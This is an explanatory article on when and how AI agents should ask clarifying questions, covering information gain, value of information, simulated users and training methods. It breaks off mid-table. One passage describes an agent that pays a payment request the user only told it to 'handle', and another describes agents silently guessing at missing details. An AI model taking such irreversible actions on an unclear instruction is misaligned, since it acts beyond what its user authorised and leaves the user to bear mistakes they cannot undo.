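# What makes a clarifying question good: aim, timing, form and burden on the user

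## What a clarifying question does and how questions differ

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user, before or during the work, to get information missing from the request. An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task over many steps. It searches, reads files, runs code or calls other software, and looks at the result before choosing the next step. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which leaves things out.

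Designers of dialogue systems and search engines met the problem long before today's agents existed. In 1999 Eric Horvitz drew up twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user, which Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023) reprint in *Conversational Information Seeking*. They include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties and limiting the harm from poor guesses. Poor guesses do more harm when agents make them, because an agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions based on one misreading, while a search engine that misreads a query returns a bad page of results and the user types the query again.

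### Underspecified requests

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to produce a quarterly report. The instruction doesn't specify whether to use calendar quarters, which start in January, April, July and October, or fiscal quarters, which follow the company's own accounting year and can start in other months. The agent spends thirty actions building a table on calendar quarters before discovering that the user meant fiscal ones. One question at the second step could have avoided all of that work.

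Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the agent needs to produce what the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines the term more exactly, calling a request underspecified when its wording and the context available to the agent, taken together, do not single out the intended course of action. The same wording can therefore be underspecified in one setting but not in another. For example, "produce the quarterly report" may need no question if the agent can open the last report and see that it runs from February to April.

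Ambiguity is closely related to underspecification, and authors distinguish the two differently. She and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of language. "Quarter" has two senses whatever the agent knows, and the request is underspecified only if nothing available to the agent settles which one is meant. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), whose *LHAW* method deliberately makes complete tasks incomplete, call a request ambiguous when each reading leads to a different but complete answer, and underspecified when nobody could fulfil it without the missing information. By that test, the quarterly report is closer to ambiguity. The wider sense of "underspecified" is more useful for studying questions, because in both cases the agent cannot tell from what it has which result the user wants.

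Pu and colleagues also sort the missing information into four kinds: goal, constraint, input and context. The goal may be unclear, as in "Write the summary" with no audience or length given. A constraint may be unclear, as in "List top customers", where the ranking could be by revenue or by count. An input may be unclear, as in "Use the latest dataset" when the user hasn't specified where it is stored. Context is the business knowledge and jargon that the user takes for granted, as in "Send the report to the team" where the company has several teams. The fiscal year fits best under context. An actual request for a quarterly report could easily have gaps of all four kinds, and then the number and order of the questions matter as well as their wording.

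### Guessing, finding out and asking

An agent with an underspecified request can guess, find out for itself, or ask.

An assistant that guesses instead of asking can declare its assumption or make it silently. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. They sorted runs by whether the agent, given an incomplete query, continued with no sign of having noticed the gap, stated an assumption and continued, or stopped to ask. The user can read a declared assumption ("I have used calendar quarters") in a moment and object to it, though the table already exists by then. If a silent guess is wrong, the user has to notice the error unaided, trace its source, and start the job again.

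Some wrong guesses cannot be corrected afterwards. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, although the user might have wanted to reject it or just be told about it. The payment is consistent with the instruction, but She and colleagues still class it as misaligned because nothing in the request or the context justified that reading over the others.

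When the agent looks for an answer itself, it uses its own time instead of the user's. It may be able to work out the fiscal year from last year's reports or the finance department's handbook, but these will not show whether this user wants the report for the board or for the bank. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should learn to distinguish uncertainty that more searching can resolve from information that only the user can supply.

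Asking a clarifying question replaces the agent's guess with the user's own answer, but an agent that asks about everything in effect hands the task back to the user. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking, which are interruption (the user has to drop one thing and think about another), delay while the work waits for a reply, and a loss of trust if the questions keep coming.

### Four choices in asking

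Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, treat deciding whether to ask and wording the question as separate skills that an agent must learn together. Wording is only part of how to ask. Once an agent has decided to ask, it also has to choose what its questions should find out, which ones to ask together, when to ask them and what form they should take.

The aim of a clarifying question can be generic or targeted. A generic question, such as "Can you give more details?", would fit almost any request. A targeted question asks about one specific unknown in the request, such as the kind of quarter. Zamani and colleagues reproduce a classification of the clarifying questions that members of question-and-answer websites ask each other, which includes both "Can you add more details to this question?" and "What OS are you using?" A generic question leaves the user to work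 out what is missing, and the user may well have thought the request was complete. A question can mention the topic and still be generic. Some systems fill in a template such as "What would you like to know about ___?", which fits any topic.

Grouping concerns how many questions go into one message. Batching means asking several at once, such as whether quarters are fiscal or calendar, which subsidiaries to include, and which currency to use. Incremental asking means asking one question, or a few, and using the answers to choose the next. The difference matters when one answer affects whether another question is needed. For example, the agent may need to know when the fiscal year begins, but only if the user wants fiscal quarters. An agent that batches must either include that question in case it is needed or ask it in a later message. A batch differs from a compound question, which asks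 for several things in one sentence, so the user may answer only part of it. Pu and colleagues count compound questions as a fault.

An agent can ask clarifying questions before it starts work or during it. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, the agent asks its questions before it writes any code. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent tries a tool first and, if the call fails because something is missing, asks the user for it. As Gulati and colleagues point out, an agent that asks very early may ask about something it would soon have found in the files, while one that asks late has already acted on its assumption. The timing of questions doesn't determine whether they are grouped. An agent can send a batch halfway through the work or ask one question at a time before starting.

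The last choice is the question's form. A question with options gives the user a few answers to choose from ("Fiscal quarters or calendar quarters?"), and a yes-or-no question gives only two. With an open-ended question, the user answers in their own words.

A question's aim and form are independent, though easy to confuse, so an open-ended question need not be vague, nor a list of options precise. "Which date range should the report cover?" is targeted and open-ended, because it asks about a single unknown and the user may write anything from "last quarter" to a pair of dates. "Is there anything else I should know, yes or no?" is generic and closed. It offers only two answers but could follow any request, and the agent would learn nothing about the date range from a yes. Comparing a vague open-ended question with a precise list of options therefore changes both aim and form, so the result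 cannot be attributed to either one.

### How researchers measure the quality of questions

Researchers usually judge clarifying questions by whether the agent succeeds at the task after receiving answers. They run the same task with the complete request, with the incomplete request and no chance to ask, and with the incomplete request plus answers. Success with the complete request is the ceiling and success without answers is the floor, and good questions should raise the agent above the floor. Because agents behave differently from run to run, Pu and colleagues and Gulati and colleagues try each task three times and credit the agent if at least one attempt succeeds, a score called pass@3. This score is lenient because an agent that succeeds once in three attempts earns the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

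Task success takes no account of how many questions the agent needed. Pu and colleagues therefore also report the success gained per question:

gain per question = (success with asking − success without asking) ÷ number of questions asked

Suppose two agents each solve 40 percent of a set of tasks without asking questions. One reaches 60 percent with 50 questions, a gain of 0.4 percentage points per question. The other reaches 70 percent with 150 questions, a gain of 0.2 points per question. The second agent completes more tasks, but the first makes better use of its user's attention, and gain per question doesn't show which agent a given user would prefer. The measure is also an average, so one excellent question and two useless ones can score the same as three mediocre ones. An agent can also keep its average high by asking rarely and leaving most of the tasks it fails unsolved.

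People's ratings come closer to measuring what bothers users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), participants filled in a survey after each conversation with a customer-service agent. They rated the number of clarifying questions as too few, about right or too many, and the effort of answering them as low, medium or high. They also rated how smooth the exchange was and said whether they would use the agent again. Such ratings record an impression after the fact, so a person who got the wrong report without noticing may still rate the conversation highly.

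The remaining measure is the time or effort that questions require, which makes up most of the user burden. Time can be recorded with a clock, but effort is harder to measure, and some studies infer it from the question itself. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, grade a question as low effort if its answer is in the full version of the request, which the agent has not seen. The grade is medium if the question goes beyond that version and the user declines to answer, and high if the user would have to look something up or do extra work. An agent that asks nothing and gets a vague request wrong also scores as high effort, since the user has to find and fix the mistake. These grades measure answerability, meaning whether the user has the information and can supply it, so ten low-effort questions in a row might still be tiresome.

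Researchers can also score a question before anyone answers it, by its expected information gain (how much the answer would reduce uncertainty on average) or its value of information (how much the answer would improve the final result on average).

### Simulated users

In many of these experiments, the agent's questions are answered by a simulated user, a language model that has the full request and replies in place of a person. Pu and colleagues use a typical setup. They take a complete task, such as a report by fiscal quarter, and delete the word "fiscal". The agent receives the shortened request. The simulator receives the original, a note of what is missing, and instructions to answer questions about the missing piece and otherwise tell the agent to use its best judgment. This setup is inexpensive and repeatable, and the experimenter knows exactly what information a good question should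 bring out.

A simulated user is badly suited to the study of annoyance. It has no other work to do, and it follows the same rule for the tenth question as for the first. It also has the answer, whereas a real user may have to call the finance department to get it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that language models playing users are predictable, cooperative and tidy in their phrasing.

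Zhou and colleagues tested this directly by giving the same customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The simulators volunteered more at the start, were uniformly polite and seldom pushed back when something went wrong. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only those, while a simulator on the same task answered in full, friendly sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also found simulated users more polite than people and more likely to ask questions of their own. The simulators were also worse stand-ins for some groups, notably speakers of African American Vernacular English, than for others.

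Asking the simulator to rate the conversation does not help much, because the language models that Zhou and colleagues tested as raters judged the experience more favourably than people had. When the same researchers told one simulator to reveal information gradually and show frustration after errors, some of its habits became more like people's, but it resembled them less overall. Sun and colleagues instead assign each simulated user a preference, such as for questions only at the beginning or for no questions at all. This can test whether an agent respects a preference, but it can't show how many real users hold that preference or how strongly, because the experimenters assigned it.

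Simulated users are better evidence on whether a question brings out the missing fact and whether that fact improves the result. But Zhou and colleagues found that agents looked more successful with most general-purpose simulators than with people, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated scores were too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. No standard correction will therefore turn a simulated score into a human one. The human comparisons are also limited, because the participants were playing customers from a script, and people with a real deadline may have less patience.

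### The competing views

Advice differs on what to ask, when to ask it and in what form. One view is that the agent should ask about the unknown whose answer would most change the result; another is that it should ask only what the user can answer, even if a different answer would be more useful. Advocates of batching would ask every question at the start, so that the user is interrupted only once. Advocates of incremental asking would ask one question at a time, so that each answer can shape the next question or make it unnecessary. Some favour offering options because choosing from a list takes less effort than composing a reply, while others favour open-ended questions because the right answer may not be on the list.

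## The case for asking about the unknown that would most change the result

On one view, a question is worth the user's time only if the answer could change what the agent does, and it is worth more of that time when a wrong choice would do more harm. For example, an agent about to build a quarterly report could ask whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, because the answer could change the whole report. It would have no reason to ask who founded the company unless the report needed the founder's name.

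*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) gives an example from an online help forum. Someone wants help configuring environment variables on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, but doesn't say which version they have. A helper could ask which version it is, what make the wifi card is, or whether the machine runs one exact build of the system. Rao and Daumé recommend asking for the version, because the answer will probably be useful and the user can probably give it.

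The wifi question and the exact-build question fail for different reasons. The helper can't predict the make of the wifi card, but it has no bearing on the problem. The exact build is relevant, but the answer is almost certainly no, and the helper would learn little from that.

### Bits and value

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and the sum is over all possibilities. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities and 2 bits for four. If one of two possibilities has a probability of 90 percent, the entropy is 0.47 bits. It is zero when one possibility is certain.

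Expected information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer a weighted by its probability:

EIG = H(now) − Σ P(a) × H(after a)

Dennis Lindley proposed this measure for scientific experiments in 1956. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) cites his proposal and applies the measure to questions. An experimenter who can run only one more experiment should prefer the one expected to remove the most uncertainty, and an agent can choose its next question the same way.

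Ronald Howard, a decision theorist, set out the value of information in 1966. His measure concerns what a person does with an answer:

value = Σ P(a) × (expected result of the best action after a) − (expected result of the best action now)

The agent should ask a question when the value of knowing the answer outweighs the burden of asking, which includes the user's time and the delay. If several questions qualify, it should start with the one whose value most exceeds its burden. Leaving that burden aside, the value is never negative, because the agent can ignore a useless answer and act as planned. It is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same action.

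### The quarterly report in numbers

As an invented example, suppose the user is equally likely to mean fiscal or calendar quarters, and a wrong guess wastes 10 units of the user's effort. An agent that guesses will be wrong half the time and waste 5 units on average. Asking avoids that loss and removes 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question is worth 5 units before subtracting the burden of the question itself.

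The user may also prefer one of four chart styles, all equally likely. A guess will be wrong three times in four, but the loss from a wrong style is only 0.5, since the user can change it in a few clicks. Asking therefore avoids an expected loss of only 0.375, although the answer removes 2 bits of uncertainty.

| Question | Information gained | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal or calendar quarters? | 1 bit | 5 |
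| Which of these four chart styles? | 2 bits | 0.375 |
| Any more details? | 0.3 bits | 1.5 |

An agent that chooses questions by how many bits of information they yield would ask about the charts first, while one that chooses them by how much the answer would improve the result would ask about the quarters. If each question puts a burden of 1 unit on the user, the second agent would then pick a chart style itself and start work.

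The generic question in the last row gets the definition of a quarter from 30 percent of users. The other users' replies don't address it, so the agent still has to guess. The question's value is therefore 30 percent of 5, or 1.5. If the burden of answering is 1 unit, asking it is still better than not asking, but if the burden is 2 units, only the targeted question is worth asking.

The probabilities matter as much as the stakes. If nine in ten users of this agent mean calendar quarters, that guess will be wrong one time in ten, so the question about quarters is worth 1 instead of 5. A user who has to stop and think about the question might reasonably prefer the agent to guess and state its assumption.

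### Learning from questions that people asked

A program that follows this rule has to estimate how likely each answer is and how much it would help. Rao and Daumé did so before large language models were available, by borrowing from a forum's archive. Given a new post, their system first finds the ten most similar posts and collects the question that someone asked under each, together with the reply. One neural network then estimates how likely each of the collected replies would be if the system put a particular question to the new poster. A second network estimates how complete the post would be with that reply added. The system multiplies the two figures for each reply and adds up the products:

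score of a question = Σ P(reply) × usefulness of the post with that reply added

Rao and Daumé call this the expected value of perfect information and credit the idea to Avriel and Williams (1970). Howard's formula also subtracts the result of acting now, which is the same for every question about a given post, so leaving it out doesn't change how the questions rank.

The system was built from about 77,000 posts on three technical help sites, and ten experts judged 500 of them. For each post, two experts each picked the best of ten candidate questions. The system's top choice matched one of the experts' picks 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for a random choice and 25.2 percent for a similar network that didn't weigh up alternative replies. The candidates included the question that someone had actually asked under the post. With that question removed, the differences between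 the neural networks were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the value calculation itself helped is weak.

The experts seldom agreed on a single best question. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.87 when Rao and Daumé checked only whether one expert's favourite was acceptable to the other. Most posts had several good questions, which suggests that avoiding a useless question matters more than finding the best one.

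"Usefulness" also has a narrow meaning here. The second network learned to score replies that belonged to a post above replies from elsewhere, so it measures resemblance to what people on the forum asked, not whether the poster's problem got solved.

### Trying out the answers before asking

An agent can use a large language model to guess what the user might want, write candidate questions and predict the replies, so it no longer needs an archive.

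Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, do this in six steps. Applied to the quarterly report, the agent would:

1. draft a number of different reports, all consistent with the request;
2. write several candidate questions;
3. answer every question once for each draft, as if that draft were the one the user wanted;
4. score each question by its expected information gain minus its cost;
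5. ask the question with the highest score;
6. add the user's reply to the request and start again.

The agent scores a question by counting how many drafts fit each answer. If ten of twenty drafts use fiscal quarters and ten use calendar quarters, asking which to use gains 1 bit of information. If only one of the twenty differs from the rest, asking about that difference gains 0.29 bits. The best yes-or-no question therefore divides the drafts in half. Questions with more possible answers can gain more, and the agent could even list every draft and ask the user to pick one. Kobalczyk and colleagues reject this because the user would have to examine the whole list. They prefer questions with a few answers that divide the drafts evenly. Their formula subtracts a penalty for each question, but in the experiments they gave every question the same penalty, so it never affected which one the agent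 asked.

They tested the method on a ten-question version of the game 20 Questions, in which one language model had to guess which of 15 animals another had in mind, without seeing the list. The score runs from 0, if the right animal is missing from the model's ten guesses, to 10, if it comes first. These are the average scores after the tenth question:

| Model | Writes one question | Writes five, picks one by judgment | Picks by bits, using its own probabilities | Picks by bits, treating guesses as equally likely |
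|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

Counting bits gave the best score for every model when the program treated the guesses as equally likely. It beat GPT-4o-mini's own judgment by only a small margin.

In a second test, the models wrote short programs, and each question asked what the program should do with a particular input. On 48 problems from HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote correct code about 45 percent of the time with no questions. After four yes-or-no questions, it reached 70.8 percent when it wrote the questions directly and 85.6 percent when they were selected by information gain. For GPT-4o-mini, the same comparison gave 79.6 and 81.5 percent. Its gap was wider on APPS, a set of harder problems, at 62.9 and 75.3 percent. The replies came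 from running a correct program, so they were always right and available. Some of the improvement may also come from the replies serving as worked examples, which help a model write code even when the instructions are complete.

*BED-LLM* corrects a weakness in counting how evenly a question divides the possibilities. People's answers are sometimes unpredictable even when the agent knows everything relevant about them. Someone's favourite ice cream is hard to guess, but it tells a film recommender nothing. Choudhury and colleagues therefore use an equivalent form of Lindley's measure:

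EIG = (entropy of the answer now) − (average entropy of the answer if the agent already knew the truth)

They illustrate this with a game in which the agent has to identify a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if the agent knew who the man was, so asking gains 0.80 bits of information about his identity. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who he was would only reduce that to 0.88, so asking gains 0.01 bits. Asking "Was this person born in Antarctica?" gains almost nothing because the answer is no for every candidate.

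Choudhury and colleagues tested *BED-LLM* on the full game of 20 Questions, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 objects. It raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask an informative question. GPT-4o identified 45 percent of the celebrities when prompted directly, 63 percent when it chose the question that split the candidates most evenly, and 86 percent with *BED-LLM*. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the same candidate questions and told it to pick the most informative, it identified only 50 percent, which suggests that it found writing good questions easier than recognising the best ones.

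A second experiment is closer to what an assistant does. The agent asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten films, which the user rated. *BED-LLM*'s recommendations were rated higher than those from direct prompting, but the margin was smaller than in the guessing game. Ratings did not improve when the agent chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were.

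The models in these two papers date from 2024 or earlier, and Kobalczyk and colleagues found smaller gains for the more capable ones. A newer model may choose questions nearly as well without the calculation. The calculation is also slow, because the agent has to imagine many outcomes and answer many questions about them before it asks the user anything.

### Training a model to ask

The alternative is to do the calculation during training, so that the finished model can write a good question straight away. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, published in June 2026, does this with a small model, the clarifier, which watches another agent's tool calls and steps in when one reveals a gap in the request. The researchers know the user's true goal, because it comes with the training task. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a description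 of that goal, and the reward is the rise in this probability:

reward = (log-probability of the true goal after the question and reply) − (log-probability of the true goal before them)

The researchers average both figures over the length of the goal so that long goals don't get larger rewards. In training, the clarifier writes several questions for the same situation, a simulated user answers each, and the training procedure makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely. Asking nothing gets a reward of zero, and a question that only adds distracting text can get a negative reward, so the clarifier also learns when not to ask.

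The trained clarifier was tested on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, using 115 tasks from a shop and 50 from an airline. Across five agents, it raised average success from 23.6 percent without questions to 27.3 percent, with 1.2 questions per task and 0.3 extra steps in total. An untrained clarifier more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success was 23.0 percent, slightly lower than without questions.

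One comparison supports rewarding questions for their effect. The researchers trained another clarifier on a language model's opinion of how good each question was. With the smallest agent, this clarifier matched the information-gain clarifier on the shop tasks but reached only 8.0 percent on the airline tasks, compared with 17.3 percent for the information-gain clarifier and 14.3 percent for the agent with no questions. The information-gain clarifier's 3-point lead over asking no questions amounts to only one or two of the 50 tasks. The agent also had little to gain from clarification, since most of its failures had other causes: giving it the complete request from the start raised its average success only from 15.4 to 18 percent.

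Raising the limit on questions at first increased average success from about 15 to over 21 percent, but success levelled off or fell as the limit increased further. The researchers suggest that redundant exchanges clutter the conversation and disrupt the agent's reasoning. Under Howard's definition, a free answer can never make the result worse, but that holds only for someone who can ignore a useless answer.

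Li and colleagues use a similar reward in CIGAsk, their training method of September 2026, with two changes. First, they compare the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, keeping the agent's question in place both times, so the agent gets no reward for a question whose wording alone makes the correct answer more likely. Second, they compute the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't change as the agent learns. A separate bonus teaches the agent when to ask by rewarding questions about ambiguous queries and penalising missed and unnecessary questions.

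Their main test, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables. CIGAsk scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. Before this training, the same model never asked anything and scored 0.581. Trained with the bonus for asking at the right time but without the information-gain reward, it scored 0.744. When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with the model in training, the score dropped to 0.607.

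One of their examples compares a generic question with a targeted one. A simulated user asks for the operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model without the training asks for more context, the user repeats that the query is about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and gives the right figure.

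The trained model still asks too often. It asked questions about 87 percent of the ambiguous queries and 26 percent of the clear ones, and only 16 percent of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous. At those rates, about three in five of its questions go to users whose queries were already clear. Li and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user and trained each version only once, so the smaller differences between versions may be partly luck.

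### The cost of being wrong

None of these language-model methods accounts for how bad each mistake would be. Kobalczyk et al. and Choudhury et al. measure information in bits, which is reasonable in 20 Questions, where every wrong guess is equally wrong. For the quarterly report, that measure would put the question about chart style first. The clarifier's reward has the same flaw, because a reply that settles the chart style can raise the probability of the full goal more than one that settles the quarters. CIGAsk comes nearer to measuring value, since it gives no reward for a reply that has no effect on the correct answer. But it doesn't distinguish a harmless error from a ruinous one.

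Howard's rule depends on how much harm each wrong guess would do. An agent will seldom know this exactly, but it could often make a rough estimate from the work it would have to redo. In the example from Gulati and colleagues, building the table on the wrong quarters wasted thirty actions, while changing a chart might take one or two. Even that rough estimate is enough to rank the two questions correctly.

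### What the agent hasn't thought of

The main objection to this approach is that an agent can score only the possibilities it has generated. Suppose the user wants the quarterly report because the company is about to sell a division, and the report should leave that division out. If none of the agent's drafts leaves it out, the agent won't score any question about doing so. But if the agent asked "Is there anything else I should know?", the user might mention it immediately. Defenders of generic questions can therefore argue that the figure of 1.5 in the illustration is too low, because it counts only what the question reveals about the quarters.

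The objection is valid within limits, and the same arithmetic shows what they are. The targeted question is worth 5 and the generic one 1.5, so for the generic question to match it, the unforeseen matters it brings up would have to be worth another 3.5 on average. If one user in ten mentions such a matter, missing it would have to mean a loss of 35 units, more than three times the loss from using the wrong quarters. A loss that large could well occur when a company is selling a division, but it is less likely with a routine report.

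A generic question also doesn't guarantee a useful reply. The user in the financial example repeated the query because nothing in the question indicated what was missing. A targeted question can prompt people to think of things too. Kobalczyk and colleagues cite 2023 work by Belinda Li and others, which found that answering a language model's questions often brought out aspects of a task that nobody had anticipated. The model asked specific questions and gave people examples to label, as well as asking open-ended questions, so the finding supports dialogue in general more than generic questions.

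Agents can also widen the range of possibilities they consider. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that telling the model to produce a diverse and representative set made its guesses more varied, especially when it produced only a few. *BED-LLM* generates new possibilities after each reply, so a surprising answer can lead to ones it missed at first. Neither technique helps with a fact that only the user could know, such as the planned sale. A sensible compromise is to ask the targeted questions first and add a generic one at the end if the stakes are high. By then the generic question no longer takes the place of a better one, and the user has a clearer idea of what the agent needs.

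The experiments can't show how often a generic question would help in this way, because their tasks contain a fixed set of missing facts, with no planned sale for the user to mention. In the June 2026 study, the simulated user in training revealed task information only when a question was specific and relevant. The researchers did this so that the clarifier couldn't earn rewards with vague questions, but it also guaranteed that generic questions would do badly.

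### Unreliable probabilities

An agent that misjudges the probabilities will misjudge the value of its questions. Suppose it assumes a 95 percent chance that a user means calendar quarters, when half of its users mean fiscal ones. It will value the question at 0.5 instead of 5, decide that asking isn't worth 1 unit of the user's time, and build the wrong table for everyone who means fiscal quarters.

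Language models make errors of this kind. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models concentrate heavily on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. GPT-4o also regularly proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and more often as the game went on. When the researchers left those candidates in, its success rate with animals fell from 93 to 25 percent. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' animal game, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama3-70B did worse when the program counted bits of information using the models' own probabilities than when the models simply wrote a question.

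Both teams respond by discarding the model's probabilities and treating all the remaining possibilities as equally likely. This works well for choosing between questions but poorly for deciding whether to ask at all, because an agent that treats fiscal and calendar quarters as equally likely will ask every user which they mean, even in a company where nobody uses fiscal quarters. An agent with a record of what its users wanted in the past could instead use how often they wanted each option. Kobalczyk and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover how to detect an ambiguous request or when to stop asking.

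### Looking only one question ahead

Most of these methods choose each question as if it were the last, which can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can deliver a standard report worth 5, or a tailored one worth 10 if it gets two details right and nothing otherwise. Each detail has two equally likely answers. If the agent learns only one, the tailored report has an even chance of being right, so it is worth 5 on average, the same as the standard one. Asking one question therefore adds nothing, but asking both adds 5, so an agent that values them one at a time will ask neither. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that real models also tend to stop early when several facts are missing at once, though not necessarily for this reason.

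Counting bits partly makes up for this. Suppose eight equally likely animals remain in a guessing game, and four are mammals. If the agent has to guess straight after the reply, "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it a toucan?" are equally useful, since either raises its chance of being right from one in eight to two in eight. But the mammal question gains 1 bit and the toucan question 0.54. With three questions, an agent that keeps halving the list will always find the animal, while one that starts with the toucan will find it at most five times in eight. When more questions are to follow, counting bits reflects how much an answer helps the rest of the search, which the value of an immediate guess leaves out.

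Planning several questions ahead would solve the problem properly, but the work grows quickly. With five candidate questions at each turn and two possible replies to each, an agent looking three questions ahead has to consider a thousand sequences. For a report with two or three missing facts, it may be simpler to judge the questions as a group and ask them all if the answers are worth the user's effort.

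## The case for asking only what the user can answer

A question can address the right gap and still be useless because the user can't answer it. Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report asks the sales manager who ordered it which exchange rates the finance department applies to overseas sales. The answer would change many of the figures, but she doesn't know which rates apply. If she says so, the question has wasted her time. If she guesses, the agent may build the report on a mistake. And if the agent can look up the rates in the finance handbook, it had no reason to interrupt her.

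On this view, an agent should ask only for information that the user has and that the agent can't get for itself.

### The chance of getting an answer

The value of an answer matters only if the user can give one, so the agent should multiply that value by the chance of getting it:

value of asking = (chance that the user can answer × value of the answer) − burden of the question

Howard's formula for the value of information supports asking only what the user can answer, because it averages over every possible reply, including "I don't know." That reply usually leaves the agent to do what it would have done anyway, so it adds nothing to the average. An agent that leaves it out will overrate difficult questions. The question takes the user effort either way, and may take more when she doesn't know the answer, because she may search for a while before giving up.

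Here are some invented figures for the sales manager:

| Question | Value of the answer | Chance that she can answer | Value before burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal or calendar quarters? | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |
| Which exchange rates does finance use? | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Who founded the company? | 0 | 90% | 0 |

The question about quarters is the better one to ask, even though the exchange rates matter more than twice as much. If the handbook also settles the rates nine times in ten, asking her about them can help only the other one time in ten, and the value of that question falls from 2.4 to 0.24.

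*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes this kind of estimate before each question. The agent uses a language model to simulate the user, and it subtracts a penalty for reading the question and writing the answer. It will predict "I don't know" only if the simulated user gives that answer, which may be rare because the model's input has just specified what the user wants.

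How likely the user is to answer also depends on how the question is worded. A manager who can't name the exchange rates can probably forward last quarter's spreadsheet, which contains them, so asking for the spreadsheet is more likely to get the rates.

### What software agents most need to know

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to measure both halves of the formula for programming tasks. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and change requests) from open-source Python software. Each issue comes with tests that show whether an agent's fix works.

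They first read 112 issues from the wider SWE-Bench collection that experts had marked as badly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories. The table's last column shows each category's share of the total influence on success, calculated by a method explained below.

| Missing information | Example of a gap | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | No error message, or no record of where the program crashed | 34% |
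| Implementation details | No indication of which functions to change, or how | 18% |
| Version and environment | No Python version or operating system | 16% |
| Reproduction steps | No command or input that triggers the bug | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | No description of the correct output | 11% |
| External references | A link to documentation that the agent can't open | 7% |

The researchers then had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 complete issues three times, leaving out different categories each time, and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent that couldn't ask questions. The agent solved 43.8 percent of the tasks with the full issues and 23.7 percent with the shortened ones.

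It is hard to tell how much each category contributes to that drop because the categories overlap. For example, an error message helps an agent less if the agent can reproduce the failure and read the message itself. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, account for this overlap by adding the categories one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes when added.

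Suppose an agent fixes 20 percent of bugs without the error message or the version number, 40 percent with only the message, 30 percent with only the version and 60 percent with both. The message adds 20 points if it arrives first and 30 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 25. The version adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

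Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained three statistical models to predict success from the categories present, rather than running the agent on every combination, and calculated how far each category raised or lowered the predictions. The shares therefore measure how strongly each category is associated with success, not how many more bugs the agent would fix if a user supplied that category.

Error information ranked first, perhaps because an error message often points to the file or line at fault. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than an established ranking. An appendix lists different weights, which put expected behaviour above reproduction steps, but error information leads in both lists.

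The paper's table and text disagree about which category people leave out most often. The table has error information missing from 65 percent of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33 percent, while the text reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the most important one, which contradicts the paper's argument that these are different.

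### What makes a question answerable

For the other half of the formula, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write clarifying questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 then judged each question against the full and shortened versions of the issue. A question counted as answerable if only the full version contained the answer, unanswerable if neither did, and redundant if the shortened version already did.

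Comparing the answerable questions with the unanswerable ones produced a list of 60 characteristics, which the researchers grouped into four traits. The examples are theirs:

| Trait | Answerable | Unanswerable |
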